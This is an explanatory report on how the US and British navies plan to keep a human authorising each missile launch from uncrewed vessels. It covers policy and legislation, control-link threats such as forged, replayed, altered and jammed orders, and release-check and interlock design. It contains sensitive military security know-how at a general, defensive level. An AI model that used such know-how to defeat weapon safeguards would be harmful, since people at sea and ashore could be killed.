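# Human authorisation of weapon release in uncrewed vessels and the security of their control links

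## What it means to authorise a weapon release from a distance

An uncrewed vessel is a surface or underwater craft that operates with nobody aboard. The United States and Britain both plan to put missiles on such craft, and the US Navy has said that a human will still make each decision to fire. On an ordinary warship, that person sits a short walk from the launchers. The person entitled to decide for an uncrewed vessel, the authoriser, may be on a ship ten miles away or in a building on another continent. The authoriser has to send the order over a control link, which carries orders to the vessel and reports back.

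An enemy attack on the channel between the authoriser and the weapon, or an equipment failure, can cause a false release, in which the weapon fires without valid authorisation, or a denied release, in which the authoriser approves the release but the weapon does not fire. Designers can make either failure rare fairly easily, but making both rare is hard because each check added to block false orders can also block valid ones.

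### Why navies want missile ships without crews

A warship has a fixed number of launch tubes, and when they are empty it usually has to go somewhere sheltered to reload. An uncrewed vessel sailing with it adds tubes without adding sailors. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes the large American vessels as extra magazines and sensor platforms for crewed ships. They are part of a wider plan to spread the fleet's weapons over more ships, so that losing one ship means losing fewer weapons. They can also be cheaper to buy, since they don't need cabins or a galley, and they suit long or dangerous missions.

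The British reasoning is similar. In Baird Maritime's *UK Royal Navy to acquire warship replacements for Type 45 destroyers*, the Ministry of Defence promises more reach and firepower without a proportional rise in crew or cost. In The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, instead emphasises that commanders can put these vessels at risk without exposing sailors unnecessarily.

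None of this requires a machine to choose targets. A floating magazine is useful even if it fires only on orders from another ship, so a navy can want the vessel and still promise to keep a person in charge of the weapon.

### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The US Navy has scaled back its plans. Earlier versions gave the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel 16 to 32 launch tubes. In 2025 the Navy merged that project with its medium-sized counterpart to form the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which was to carry its payload in shipping containers. According to press reports quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the weapon was expected to be the Mk 70, a container with four launch cells for missiles such as the SM-6 and the Tomahawk cruise missile.

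That programme lasted eight months. In March 2026 the Navy closed it and opened a marketplace for medium vessels because the old design served one specific mission and the fleet had many, an official explained in Military Times' *US Navy launches new Golden Fleet-era USV program, terminates old one* (2026). On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 vessels from three firms at an average of $40 million each, with first deliveries due before the end of fiscal 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). The choice of firms is still in dispute. In October a court told the Navy to reconsider its exclusion of one contender, Saildrone, according to Richards (2026) in *Prototype Warfare*.

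These vessels can be fitted with weapons, but they are not missile ships. In ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*, Caudle describes them as vessels that can quickly take on new sensors, weapons and other payloads.

In autumn 2026 the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego with an older uncrewed prototype in its group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies it as the 42-metre Seahawk. "Imagine having more guns out there," said the acting Navy Secretary, Hung Cao. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* points out that Seahawk had no weapons when the Navy received it in 2021, and that the Navy has not disclosed how it is equipped now, so Cao's remark does not necessarily mean that it is armed. Live firings have so far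 come in exercises and trials, such as the launch of two missiles from a crewless sailboat that Amir (2026) reports in *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat*.

Britain is further from having a vessel, though its concept is more clearly a missile ship. *UK DIP 2026* (Scott, 2026) describes how the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 dropped the planned Type 83 destroyer and committed the Royal Navy to a mix of crewed and uncrewed ships, in which the Type 91 is the missile carrier. UK Defence Journal reports that ministers want a prototype in service by 2030 but have set no date for the class. They have promised at least £1.5 billion over four years for the whole uncrewed family but have not yet divided it between the types.

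Much of the design is also undecided. The ministry has asked industry for missile silos that can stay ready to fire for 30 days unattended, and Thomas (2026), in *Exposing the flaw in the UK’s Type 91 drone ships*, raises the possibility that no such launcher exists. Allison (2026) reports in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* that the ministry and its maritime regulator are still working out how to regulate and classify these vessels.

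The ministry intends a new crewed warship, the Common Combat Vessel, to act as the control hub for uncrewed craft. UK Defence Journal expects those ships to arrive as the Type 45 destroyers retire from the mid-2030s. If that date and the prototype's both hold, there will be no Common Combat Vessel to control the prototype in its first years, and whoever authorises a weapon release will have to do so from somewhere else.

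### From detection to release

Navies divide the path to a launch in different ways, but the following steps appear in some form in nearly all of them.

1. **Detection.** A radar, sonar, camera or satellite picks something up.
2. **Tracking.** Software joins successive detections into one moving object with a course and speed.
3. **Identification.** People, software or both work out what the object is: a frigate, an airliner, a trawler.
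4. **Decision to engage.** A commander decides to attack it, within the law and the orders in force.
5. **Weapon assignment.** Staff or software choose a launcher and a missile, check that the missile can reach, and load the target data.
6. **Authorisation.** The entitled person decides that this particular release may go ahead.
7. **Release.** The release check, the part of the vessel that blocks the firing circuit until it has verified an authorisation, lets the current through, and the missile leaves.

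A person can take part in any of the first six steps. On modern warships, computers already do most of the tracking and much of the weapon assignment while sailors watch, and few people object to that. People disagree about the role computers should have in identification, the decision to engage and the authorisation. After release, a person usually cannot intervene. Some cruise missiles accept a new target in flight, but a navy generally cannot call a weapon back.

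Commanders may want to merge the fourth and sixth steps, approving a target once and leaving the launch to follow when the missile is in range. Little is lost if the launch follows within seconds. But after an hour, the frigate may have surrendered or a ferry may have sailed between it and the uncrewed vessel, and the person who approved the target could not have taken that into account.

For a vessel that serves as a magazine, the first four steps happen mostly elsewhere. Other ships' radars find the target, and the vessel may have no sensor of its own to check their data. The order it receives therefore contains both the target data and the permission to fire, and both need protection. An enemy who cannot forge a permission could still do great harm by altering the coordinates sent with a genuine one.

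### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system does not fire unless that person approves, and *on the loop* when it will fire by itself unless that person stops it. Some ships' close-range guns have an automatic mode that puts a sailor on the loop. The gun fires at incoming missiles unless the sailor orders it to hold fire, because a missile skimming the waves leaves only seconds to react.

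In-the-loop and on-the-loop control differ in what the vessel does when it receives no message. If an enemy cuts the control link just before a launch, a vessel with a person in the loop holds its fire because it has not received approval, so the enemy has prevented the launch. A vessel with a person on the loop fires because no stop order reaches it, and the enemy has removed the only human check. An on-the-loop arrangement that is tolerable aboard a ship, where the stop button is wired, is a much weaker safeguard over a radio link that someone else can block.

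The US Navy has committed itself to the stricter version. Rear Admiral Casey Moton, then in charge of its uncrewed vessels, said that a human in the loop would always perform weapons firing (Burgess, 2021, *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says*). The promise is five years old and predates both reorganisations of the programme. It also leaves questions open, including whether one authorisation may cover a salvo and how much the person must know about the target before giving it.

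A vessel can navigate alone for a day and still depend on a person for every shot. To qualify for the 2026 order, vessels had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA. But the less often anyone needs to contact a vessel, the more the arrangement depends on the link working when someone does. According to Richards, only work with the fleet will show how commanders can use these vessels when communications degrade.

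### What a crew does that an empty vessel cannot

The crew of a warship has several chances to stop a bad firing order before launching a missile. Someone confirms that the order came from the right headquarters. The captain compares it with what the ship's own sensors and lookouts report, and can query or refuse it if, for example, the supposed warship is showing the lights of a fishing boat or the order contradicts one from ten minutes earlier. Crews still make mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, with a full crew and its own radar, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

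A release check can do only part of this work. It can verify that an order carries the right cryptographic proof and apply rules written in advance, such as a ban on firing outside a set area, but it cannot recognise that an order is strange. Any remaining judgement or refusal has to come from the authoriser, or a second person beside them, looking at a screen.

A crew also guards the ship by being aboard. Sailors notice a boat alongside at night or a panel that someone has opened, and as a last resort they can destroy the codes. An uncrewed missile vessel must go without such attention for weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires builders of medium and large uncrewed surface vessels to demonstrate that propulsion and electrical systems can run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. Britain wants the same period for its silos.

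Uncrewed vessels can be seized. In 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up a US underwater drone in the South China Sea, and in 2022 an Iranian ship towed a small American uncrewed boat until US forces arrived. Both craft carried instruments, but a missile vessel would also carry weapons and secret keys. DiDonato noted in *Two Platforms for Two Missions* in 2022 that legal experts were alarmed at the lack of an established framework for incidents at sea involving uncrewed craft.

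### Why a secret order is not yet a trustworthy one

*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A trawler with a good receiver may still pick up an order sent to the vessel, but its crew won't be able to read it.

*Authentication* is proof that an order came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Typically, the sender's equipment computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the vessel's equipment repeats the calculation on the message it receives. If someone changes even one digit of the target's position, the tags do not match and the release check rejects the order.

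Encryption and authentication both use keys, but encrypting an order does not show that it is genuine. Suppose an order is one digit, 0 for "hold" and 1 for "fire". The sender adds a secret digit and the vessel subtracts it, with 9 wrapping round to 0. If the secret is random and new for each order, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the order from the transmitted digit. But an enemy who can raise that digit by one can turn "hold" into "fire" without knowing the secret. If the secret is 7, "hold" is sent as 7, the enemy changes it to 8, and the vessel subtracts 7 and reads "fire". Real ciphers that combine a message with a secret stream have the same weakness unless an authentication tag accompanies the message.

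Shared keys also make it hard to tell who sent an order. If twenty vessels and their controllers all hold one key, a correctly encrypted message shows only that its sender had that key, and anyone who captures a vessel and extracts the key can send such messages too. Digital signatures avoid this because only the authoriser holds the key that signs orders, while the vessel holds a separate key that can only check them. But a valid signature shows only that the signing key was used, so an officer acting under threat or a thief at an unlocked terminal can still produce a valid order.

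In a *replay* attack, an enemy records a valid order and sends it again later. Suppose the authoriser orders a launch on Monday, and an enemy records the transmission without being able to read it, then re-sends it on Thursday. The copy decrypts properly and its tag is correct because it is identical to the real order, so the release check also needs a serial number or a time limit to detect the reuse.

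*Jamming* blocks a radio link with interference. For example, a powerful transmitter near the vessel can drown out a faint satellite signal. Encryption and authentication do not keep the link open, because the jammer does not need a key or forged messages. The likely result is a denied release.

*Spoofing* means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. False satellite-navigation signals, for example, can make a vessel's receiver report a position ten miles from the true one. If the vessel sets its clock by those signals, it may also be wrong about whether an order has expired.

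### Three means of authorisation

With *line-of-sight control*, a nearby ship, aircraft or shore post sends the authorisation over a direct radio or optical link. The horizon limits the range, so an aircraft can control a vessel from farther away than a ship can.

A *long-range datalink* carries the authorisation past the horizon by satellite, relay or high-frequency radio, so the authoriser can work from a distant ship or a headquarters ashore.

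A *one-time activation code* unlocks one release, or one short period, and is then void. The authoriser discloses the code once the decision to fire is made, and the release check verifies the code before enabling the firing circuit.

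## Stating what must be authorised and what must never happen

Before choosing among these means, a navy has to write down what a person must approve and which failures it will not accept. Published law and policy are of limited help, since neither the United States nor Britain has a public rule requiring a person to approve every weapon release. The US Navy has promised that a human will always do the firing, which is stricter than the Pentagon policy it operates under.

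### Directive 3000.09

That policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and amended in 2017 and 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive sets no fixed level, so a gun that defends a ship may need a different level of judgment from a missile aimed at another ship.

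American officials deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that the officials thought "control" misleading and too restrictive because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons described an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the machine recommends. Such an operator controls every strike but exercises hardly any judgment. The delegation added that people can exercise judgment through automation, for instance by setting limits in advance for software to enforce.

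The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile vessel that fires at a ship selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it fires an hour later. If the vessel selects the ship itself, the Pentagon's most senior officials have to approve the system before anyone develops it. The 2023 version exempts some defensive systems from that review, including supervised ones that protect uncrewed vessels against incoming weapons.

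The directive comes closest to requiring a human decision at the time of use in its rule on unfinished engagements, which says that a weapon unable to carry out the operator's intention must stop or request new input. Otherwise it mostly covers weapon development. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, calls the policy highly restrictive about approval, testing and protection against hacking, but finds little in it about how commanders may use the weapons afterwards. The directive sets out which reviews a navy must pass when buying a missile vessel, but not who must approve a launch or how recent that approval must be.

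On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, whether the rules were keeping pace with spending on autonomous weapons. *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, published by The Cipher Brief, reports that he said the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 version of the directive still applied in late 2026.

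Targeting doctrine changed sooner. In April the Pentagon revised its manual on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV carries their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes on-the-loop control, in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That leaves open whether each launch in a salvo is a critical decision, or only the choice to attack.

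### What Congress has required

Congress has written one rule specifically about arming these vessels. Section 227(d) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 covers large and medium uncrewed surface vessels. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation, gives the wording. The Navy may not fit an offensive weapon to such a vessel until 30 days after the Secretary of Defense has certified two things to Congress:

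- The vessel will comply with the law of armed conflict and other applicable law, with a detailed explanation of how.
- It is the most appropriate surface vessel for the offensive task, a finding the Secretary may make only after a formal comparison with the alternatives.

The law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Section 227(d) does not require human authorisation as the way to achieve this, but it is hard to write a detailed explanation for an uncrewed vessel without covering who checks the target before launch and what happens if that person cannot contact the vessel. The section has no expiry date, and on its face it would apply to the medium vessels the Navy ordered in September 2026 if the Navy wants to put offensive missiles on them.

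Section 227 also addresses the control link. Before buying a covered vessel with research funds, the Navy must certify that its critical subsystems have worked in a form representative of the real vessel. These subsystems include the engines and the communications security, such as cryptography, that protects orders.

Section 219 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Navy 180 days to ensure that its uncrewed surface vessels can operate autonomously when communications or satellite navigation fail. The Navy would then have to brief Congress on how well the vessels carry out "preauthorized mission tasks without continuous human control". The section doesn't mention weapons. Its wording clearly covers surveying a strait, but it could also cover sinking any warship that enters the strait, and a drafter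 who wanted to exclude such attacks would need to add a sentence.

Section 1015 would stop the Navy from accepting any uncrewed surface vessel until it had worked out how to operate and employ such vessels in at least one combat function, such as maritime strike or logistics. The Navy would also have to identify the authorities that currently govern their use. Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) describes a further requirement to show how small craft would fit into existing command and control.

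None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The committee sent the autonomy rule to the full House, renumbered as section 222 in the copy on Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the bill, in a vote that MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* links to disputes over Iran and the size of the budget. The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July. On 17 November the two chambers still had to negotiate a joint text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outlook uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January will lapse.

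The Senate's bill, by contrast, includes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Kelly's provision and the House's autonomy rule could both become law without contradiction, since a vessel can sail autonomously and still wait for a person's authorisation before it fires.

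### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's position resembles the American one. In a 2022 policy paper on military AI, the Ministry of Defence committed itself to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that a person could provide this involvement either by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A Type 91 that fired on its own within limits set by a commander might therefore satisfy the policy. As a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, Britain must also review the legality of every new weapon. The review would have to cover how an uncrewed missile ship distinguishes its targets, but the protocol does not require a human to approve each shot.

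The UN talks have not produced a stricter rule. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of an agreement, binding or otherwise, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The chair's drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with its rival. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and both the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025. In January 2026 Deveraux found no international agreement on what must happen before someone activates such a weapon or how much influence a person must have over it. Even if states decide in November to negotiate a treaty, drafting and ratification would take years before a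 navy had to obey it.

So the designer has to take the requirement from the navy's own promise and from an argument about what approval is good for.

### Should a person approve every release?

Moton, the admiral who promised a human in the loop for every firing, takes the strict view most clearly. Kelly's provision rests on a similar concern, though "ultimate human responsibility" need not mean separate approval for every missile. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls for guardrails in the fiscal 2027 act on grounds of safety, ethics and legal obligation.

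Requiring human approval for every release puts the final check as close as possible to the last moment when it can help. It also limits the damage from any one mistake, theft or forgery to one missile, and lets investigators later trace each launch to a person who had specific information in front of them at a known time. The practical case for this requirement is stronger on an uncrewed vessel because there is no captain to query an odd order.

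Deveraux argues the opposite for autonomous weapons in general. He thinks the debate has focused on the last seconds of a strike and neglected the decisions that shaped it, including who designed the weapon, who trained the staff, and what mission and restrictions the commander set. If a trained staff plans a lawful attack, he argues, it has already supplied the judgment the launch needs. He also warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a former chief responsible-AI ethics officer of the US Department of the Air Force, who says that the talk of loops "muddles more than it clarifies" because the answer depends on where one draws the loop.

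Others base their argument on speed. The revised targeting manual warns that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Michael gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

How much speed matters depends on what the weapon is for. If a vessel's radar is 16 metres above the sea and an incoming missile flies at five metres, the radar cannot detect it beyond about 26 kilometres. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives 86 seconds later, and at 900 metres per second it takes 29. If several arrive together, a person who needs 15 seconds to assess each one will run out of time. Approving each defensive shot would be close to useless against such a *saturation attack*, in which the enemy sends more missiles than the defence can handle at once.

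The need for speed is a good reason to exempt a close-range defensive gun from individual approval, but not the strike missiles that navies want these vessels to carry. A missile flying at 250 metres per second takes ten minutes to reach a ship 150 kilometres away, so giving a person another 30 seconds to look at the target again lengthens the attack by a twentieth.

Jamming is the harder objection, because it applies at any speed. If every launch needs outside approval, an enemy who blocks the link can prevent them all without sinking anything. Approving a broader attack beforehand removes that weakness, but then nobody reviews the decision when the facts change, and they are likely to change quickly in a battle with heavy jamming. For strike missiles, it seems better to keep requiring outside approval for each launch, accept some lost shots, and work on making approval easier to deliver.

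The American delegation's point about the button still holds. Sixteen approvals in 16 seconds are no better than one careless approval of 16 launches. A rule that requires separate approval for each launch must also give the authoriser enough time and information to refuse.

### What one approval can cover

"A human approves the release" can describe four quite different arrangements. The table applies each of them to a vessel with 16 missiles.

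| One approval covers | The person decides | The vessel decides | Most missiles that one wrongly accepted approval can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon | That one missile may go to one target | The exact second, within a time limit | 1 |
| One target | That a particular ship may be attacked | How many missiles to fire, and when to stop | 16, all at one ship |
| A salvo | That a set number may go to named targets | Order and spacing of launches | The number in the salvo |
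| An area and period | What kind of target is allowed, where and until when | Which ships fit, and when and how often to fire | 16, at any ships in the area |

Approving one weapon at a time leaves the vessel with almost nothing to decide, but the requirement must still cover details such as whether the missile in cell 5 may launch under the same approval if the one in cell 4 fails to ignite. A strict designer will forbid this, because the first missile may only be slow to ignite, and both would then launch under one approval.

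Approving a target is broader than approving a salvo because it also hands the vessel the decision to stop firing. A person watching through a distant sensor might see a frigate burning after two hits and hold the remaining weapons. The vessel may have no sensor that reaches the target, so it would have to follow a fixed rule, such as "fire four, then wait for a report". In that case the authoriser has in effect approved a salvo.

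Commanders have good reason to want salvos, because a modern warship can shoot down missiles that arrive one at a time. If a person spends 20 seconds on each of four approvals and each missile launches as soon as it is approved, the last leaves a minute after the first and arrives about a minute behind it. Approving the four as a group keeps them together, but so does sending four separate approvals with the same launch time. With separate approvals, the person still sees one attack on one screen, the release check counts every missile, and losing one message stops one missile instead of all four.

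When a person authorises attacks within an area and a period, the vessel takes over most of the tasks that earlier steps left to people. If a commander approves attacks on enemy frigates inside a square 50 kilometres on a side for the next six hours, the vessel has to find ships, decide which are frigates, and notice if one is picking up survivors or has surrendered. That is an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, but it might still pass the British test because a person set the limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of such attacks so that a person can still judge a specific attack. Six hours in a busy strait would be difficult to defend on that basis, though ten minutes in empty ocean might be easier.

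### The failures to design against

The release check must handle five failures. The requirement must list each one separately, because a measure that prevents one may have no effect on another.

- **False release.** A forged order can cause one, and so can a thief using genuine equipment, a software error or a short circuit.
- **Altered order.** The authoriser approves one thing and the vessel receives another, such as a different position or a larger number of missiles. An enemy may have changed the message, or a fault may have corrupted it.
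- **Replayed order.** The vessel accepts a genuine order for the second time.
- **Outdated order.** A genuine order arrives once, unaltered, but too late. The satellite link may have held it in a queue, or an enemy may have delayed it. The target has moved by then, or the authoriser has learned something new.
- **Denied release.** Jamming is the obvious cause, but a dead battery, a lost key or a clock that has drifted can also stop an approved launch.

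It is also a false release if the vessel fires on an altered, replayed or outdated order, since nobody validly authorised that launch at that time. Designers list these three cases separately because the remedies differ. An authentication tag detects altered orders, a record of used orders detects replayed ones, and a time limit detects outdated ones.

The list does not cover mistaken approvals. If the authoriser mistakes a ferry for a frigate, the order is still genuine, current and unaltered, so the release check will pass it. Better displays, training and perhaps a second person can reduce that risk.

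### Why stopping false orders stops some genuine ones

The release check must accept or refuse an order using only the message and a few facts about the vessel's condition. Any test strict enough to catch a good forgery will occasionally refuse a genuine order that a storm or a jammer has damaged.

Adding a test that every order must pass can block more bad orders, but it can also block more genuine ones. Suppose an order must pass four independent tests, each of which wrongly accepts one bad order in ten and wrongly refuses one genuine order in a hundred. A bad order will pass all four once in 10,000 attempts, and a genuine order 96 times in 100. A fifth such test reduces these rates to once in 100,000 and 95 times in 100. Real tests are rarely independent, since one burst of interference can disrupt several at once, but an extra test still never makes a genuine order more likely to get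 through.

The same applies to people as to tests. Suppose a navy can reach each of two officers 95 times in 100. If both must approve, it can reach them both about 90 times in 100. If either may approve, it can reach one or the other more than 99 times in 100, but a thief then needs to steal from only one of them.

An adversary can also exploit strict release checks to block legitimate orders. An adversary who cannot forge an order may still be able to damage a genuine one, which the release check will then correctly refuse. A rule that locks the vessel after several invalid orders protects against guessing, but it also lets an adversary lock the vessel by sending invalid orders. Each added precaution against false release therefore has to come with an estimate of what an adversary could do by triggering it on purpose.

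Nuclear weapons engineers call a similar conflict the *always/never* problem. The weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, but a lock that helps prevent unauthorised use can also make the weapon less reliable when its use is authorised.

Some improvements avoid the conflict. If the authoriser's equipment sends the same protected order over two separate links, the order is more likely to arrive, and an enemy gains nothing from the extra link because both copies need the same proof. The release check uses whichever copy arrives first and discards the other as a repeat. Better radios and spare power supplies have the same advantage. Designers should look for these improvements before deciding how many genuine orders they are willing to lose.

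That decision depends on the mission. The authoriser can often resend an order that failed to arrive, but nobody can recall a launched missile. For a strike on a distant ship, this is a reason to give much more weight to preventing false release than to preventing denied release. The reason is weaker when the missiles are protecting a crewed ship, because the people aboard may die if release is denied.

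### A working case

Using one example throughout makes it easier to choose among the three means. An uncrewed vessel carries 16 anti-ship missiles. Its authoriser is either on a crewed ship 20 kilometres away or in a headquarters ashore, 3,000 kilometres away. The target is a warship moving at 30 knots, about 150 kilometres from the vessel, so a missile takes ten minutes to reach it. Another ship or an aircraft tracks the target and supplies its position.

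At 30 knots the target covers 926 metres a minute. During the missile's flight it can move just over nine kilometres in any direction, so the missile may have to search a circle of about 270 square kilometres. If the position was already five minutes old at launch, the distance grows to nearly 14 kilometres and the circle to about 600 square kilometres. The missile then has more than twice as much sea to search and is more likely to encounter another ship. A time limit is therefore needed even without the risk of replay.

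The working case uses the narrowest approval, one missile at one target. A commander who wants a salvo sends several authorisations with a common launch time. With that settled, the requirement takes six sentences:

1. The vessel launches a missile only after the release check has verified an authorisation from a currently entitled person for that one launch.
2. The release check refuses any authorisation whose target, position, vessel or launch time differs from what the authoriser approved.
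3. An authorisation enables one launch at most, and the release check refuses every later copy, including after a loss of power.
4. The release check refuses an authorisation two minutes after the authoriser approved it, or once the target's position is five minutes old, even if satellite navigation supplies a false time.
5. At least 95 of every 100 valid authorisations, from the ship and from the shore alike, produce a launch within one minute under the jamming described in the test plan.
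6. No single fault in the vessel's equipment or software can complete the firing circuit without a verified authorisation.

The figures are illustrative, and a navy would derive its own from its missiles and its likely opponents. The sentences are useful because a tester can show any of them to be false, which would not be possible with "The vessel shall remain under appropriate human control". To test the sentences here, someone can change one digit of a position, cut the power and re-send an old order, or feed the vessel a false time, and see whether the circuit stays open.

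The fifth sentence is there to keep the other five honest. Without it, a vessel that never fired at all would pass.

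## Building the release check into the vessel

Five of those six sentences describe equipment aboard the vessel, and only the fifth depends mainly on the link. A secure link cannot prevent an unauthorised launch if the vessel's mission computer, which plans routes and assigns weapons, can also send a firing command to the launcher by itself. An intruder who reaches that computer does not need to forge an order, and a programming error could launch a missile without any intruder, even if the link delivers every order encrypted, signed and on time.

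### From the receiver to the firing circuit

On a simple vessel, an order would pass through five pieces of equipment:

1. **Receiver.** It turns the radio signal into data.
2. **Communications computer.** It decrypts the data and passes the order to the vessel's internal network.
3. **Mission computer.** It reads the order, picks a launcher cell and prepares the target data.
4. **Weapon controller.** It loads the target data into the missile and runs the launch sequence.
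5. **Firing circuit.** It carries current to the igniter of the missile's rocket motor.

Verifying the authorisation in the communications computer would be convenient because the cryptographic equipment is already there, but the weapon controller would then receive only a plain instruction such as "fire cell 5". It would have no way to check whether the instruction came from the authoriser or from a faulty program. Any software that can send messages on the network, even the program that monitors the bilge pumps, might be able to fire a missile.

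The release check must therefore sit between the weapon controller and the firing circuit, after the last software that can request a launch. The other computers may read the authorisation but must pass it on unchanged, with its signature. They can still lose or delay it, which prevents a release, but they cannot create a valid new one.

A verified order is little use if the missile holds different data. A compromised weapon controller could forward a genuine authorisation to attack a frigate but load the missile with the position of a ferry. To satisfy the second sentence of the requirement, the release check has to read back what the missile has stored, compare it with what the authoriser signed, and block any later change. Any program that converts the position into the missile's own format needs the same scrutiny as the release check.

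The release check also needs its own memory and clock. It should record an authorisation as used before it lets the current through. If it did so afterwards, a power failure in between could leave the authorisation looking unused after the missile had launched. If it records the use first, a power failure at that point wastes the authorisation and the authoriser has to send another, which is much less serious. The clock needs its own battery and must be accurate. If it drifts by one second a day, it will be 30 seconds out after a month at sea, a quarter of the two minutes for which an authorisation is valid.

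The main American guidance on such designs is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). The guide calls this kind of barrier a "deterministic checkpoint", a point where a person or a predictable piece of software reviews what a less predictable system plans to do. Engineers can test predictable software thoroughly because the same input always gives the same result. The guide's precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from them if it documents its reasons.

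### Two breaks in the circuit

A *hardware interlock* is a physical break in a circuit, such as an open relay, that closes only when a set condition is met. If only the release check is wired to close the relay, the mission computer cannot close it, whatever software it is running.

*MIL-STD-1901A*, the 2002 American military standard for rocket-motor ignition systems, bars the arming sequence from starting until there is a valid launch or confirmation that someone intends to launch. No single failure may defeat this protection before arming begins, and the system has to delay arming for as long as operations allow. The standard also requires designers to consider the missile, launcher and launching platform together. A navy therefore can't assume that a missile and launcher that have worked safely on destroyers will be safe on an uncrewed vessel with new control software.

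The Department of Defense recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. It also recommends that the vessel keep its power supply isolated from the firing circuit until someone intends to fire. Without power in that circuit, neither a short circuit nor a false radar image on a defensive system can set off a weapon.

Suppose each of two relays has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly closing during a patrol. If the failures are independent, both will wrongly close about once in a million patrols. But if a tenth of those failures come from something the relays share, such as a power supply or a flooded cabinet, both will wrongly close about once in 10,000 patrols. The second relay then reduces the risk by a factor of about 10, instead of the 1,000 the designer expected. Separate power supplies, separate cabinets and different makes of relay help keep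 the failures independent.

The usual limit for ignition systems is one safety failure in a million before intentional arming, but calculations of this kind deal with accidents. An attacker can choose the one combination of inputs that would almost never occur by chance, so a design that meets the limit still needs a separate security assessment.

The guide also recommends that firing require two validated messages, one to arm and one to fire, sent in that order and each produced by a separate action. This protects well against an accidental action or a single corrupted message, but does little against someone who has stolen the authoriser's signing key and can sign both. The second relay should therefore depend on something other than a signed message, such as the vessel being inside its permitted firing area and the launcher hatch being open.

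Requiring two messages also makes denied release more likely. If each message gets through 97% of the time, both arrive only about 94% of the time, which is below the required 95% unless the authoriser's equipment resends lost messages.

A navy that promises human authorisation would need to close two loopholes in the guide. The "control entity" that sends the two messages can be a person or software. Software may even give the consent to fire if it uses criteria that an operator has set or verified beforehand. The sentence "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system) could also allow the vessel to produce one of them. The first sentence of the working requirement rules out both arrangements by requiring an entitled person to authorise each launch.

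### Keeping other software out

The release check can be on the same vessel as complicated software, but the two should not share a processor or memory. The Department of Defense describes a research aircraft in which less important code overwrote safety data and crashed the flight-control computer while the aircraft was on the ground, the day before a flight. On a missile vessel, the same kind of fault could overwrite the record of used authorisations.

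The guide recommends physical and functional separation, and gives the example of a ground robot that runs stability checks and autonomous navigation on different processors. It also rules out AI control of weapon-firing systems. On the missile vessel, AI may help steer or suggest a target, but it should have no electrical path to the igniter except through the release check.

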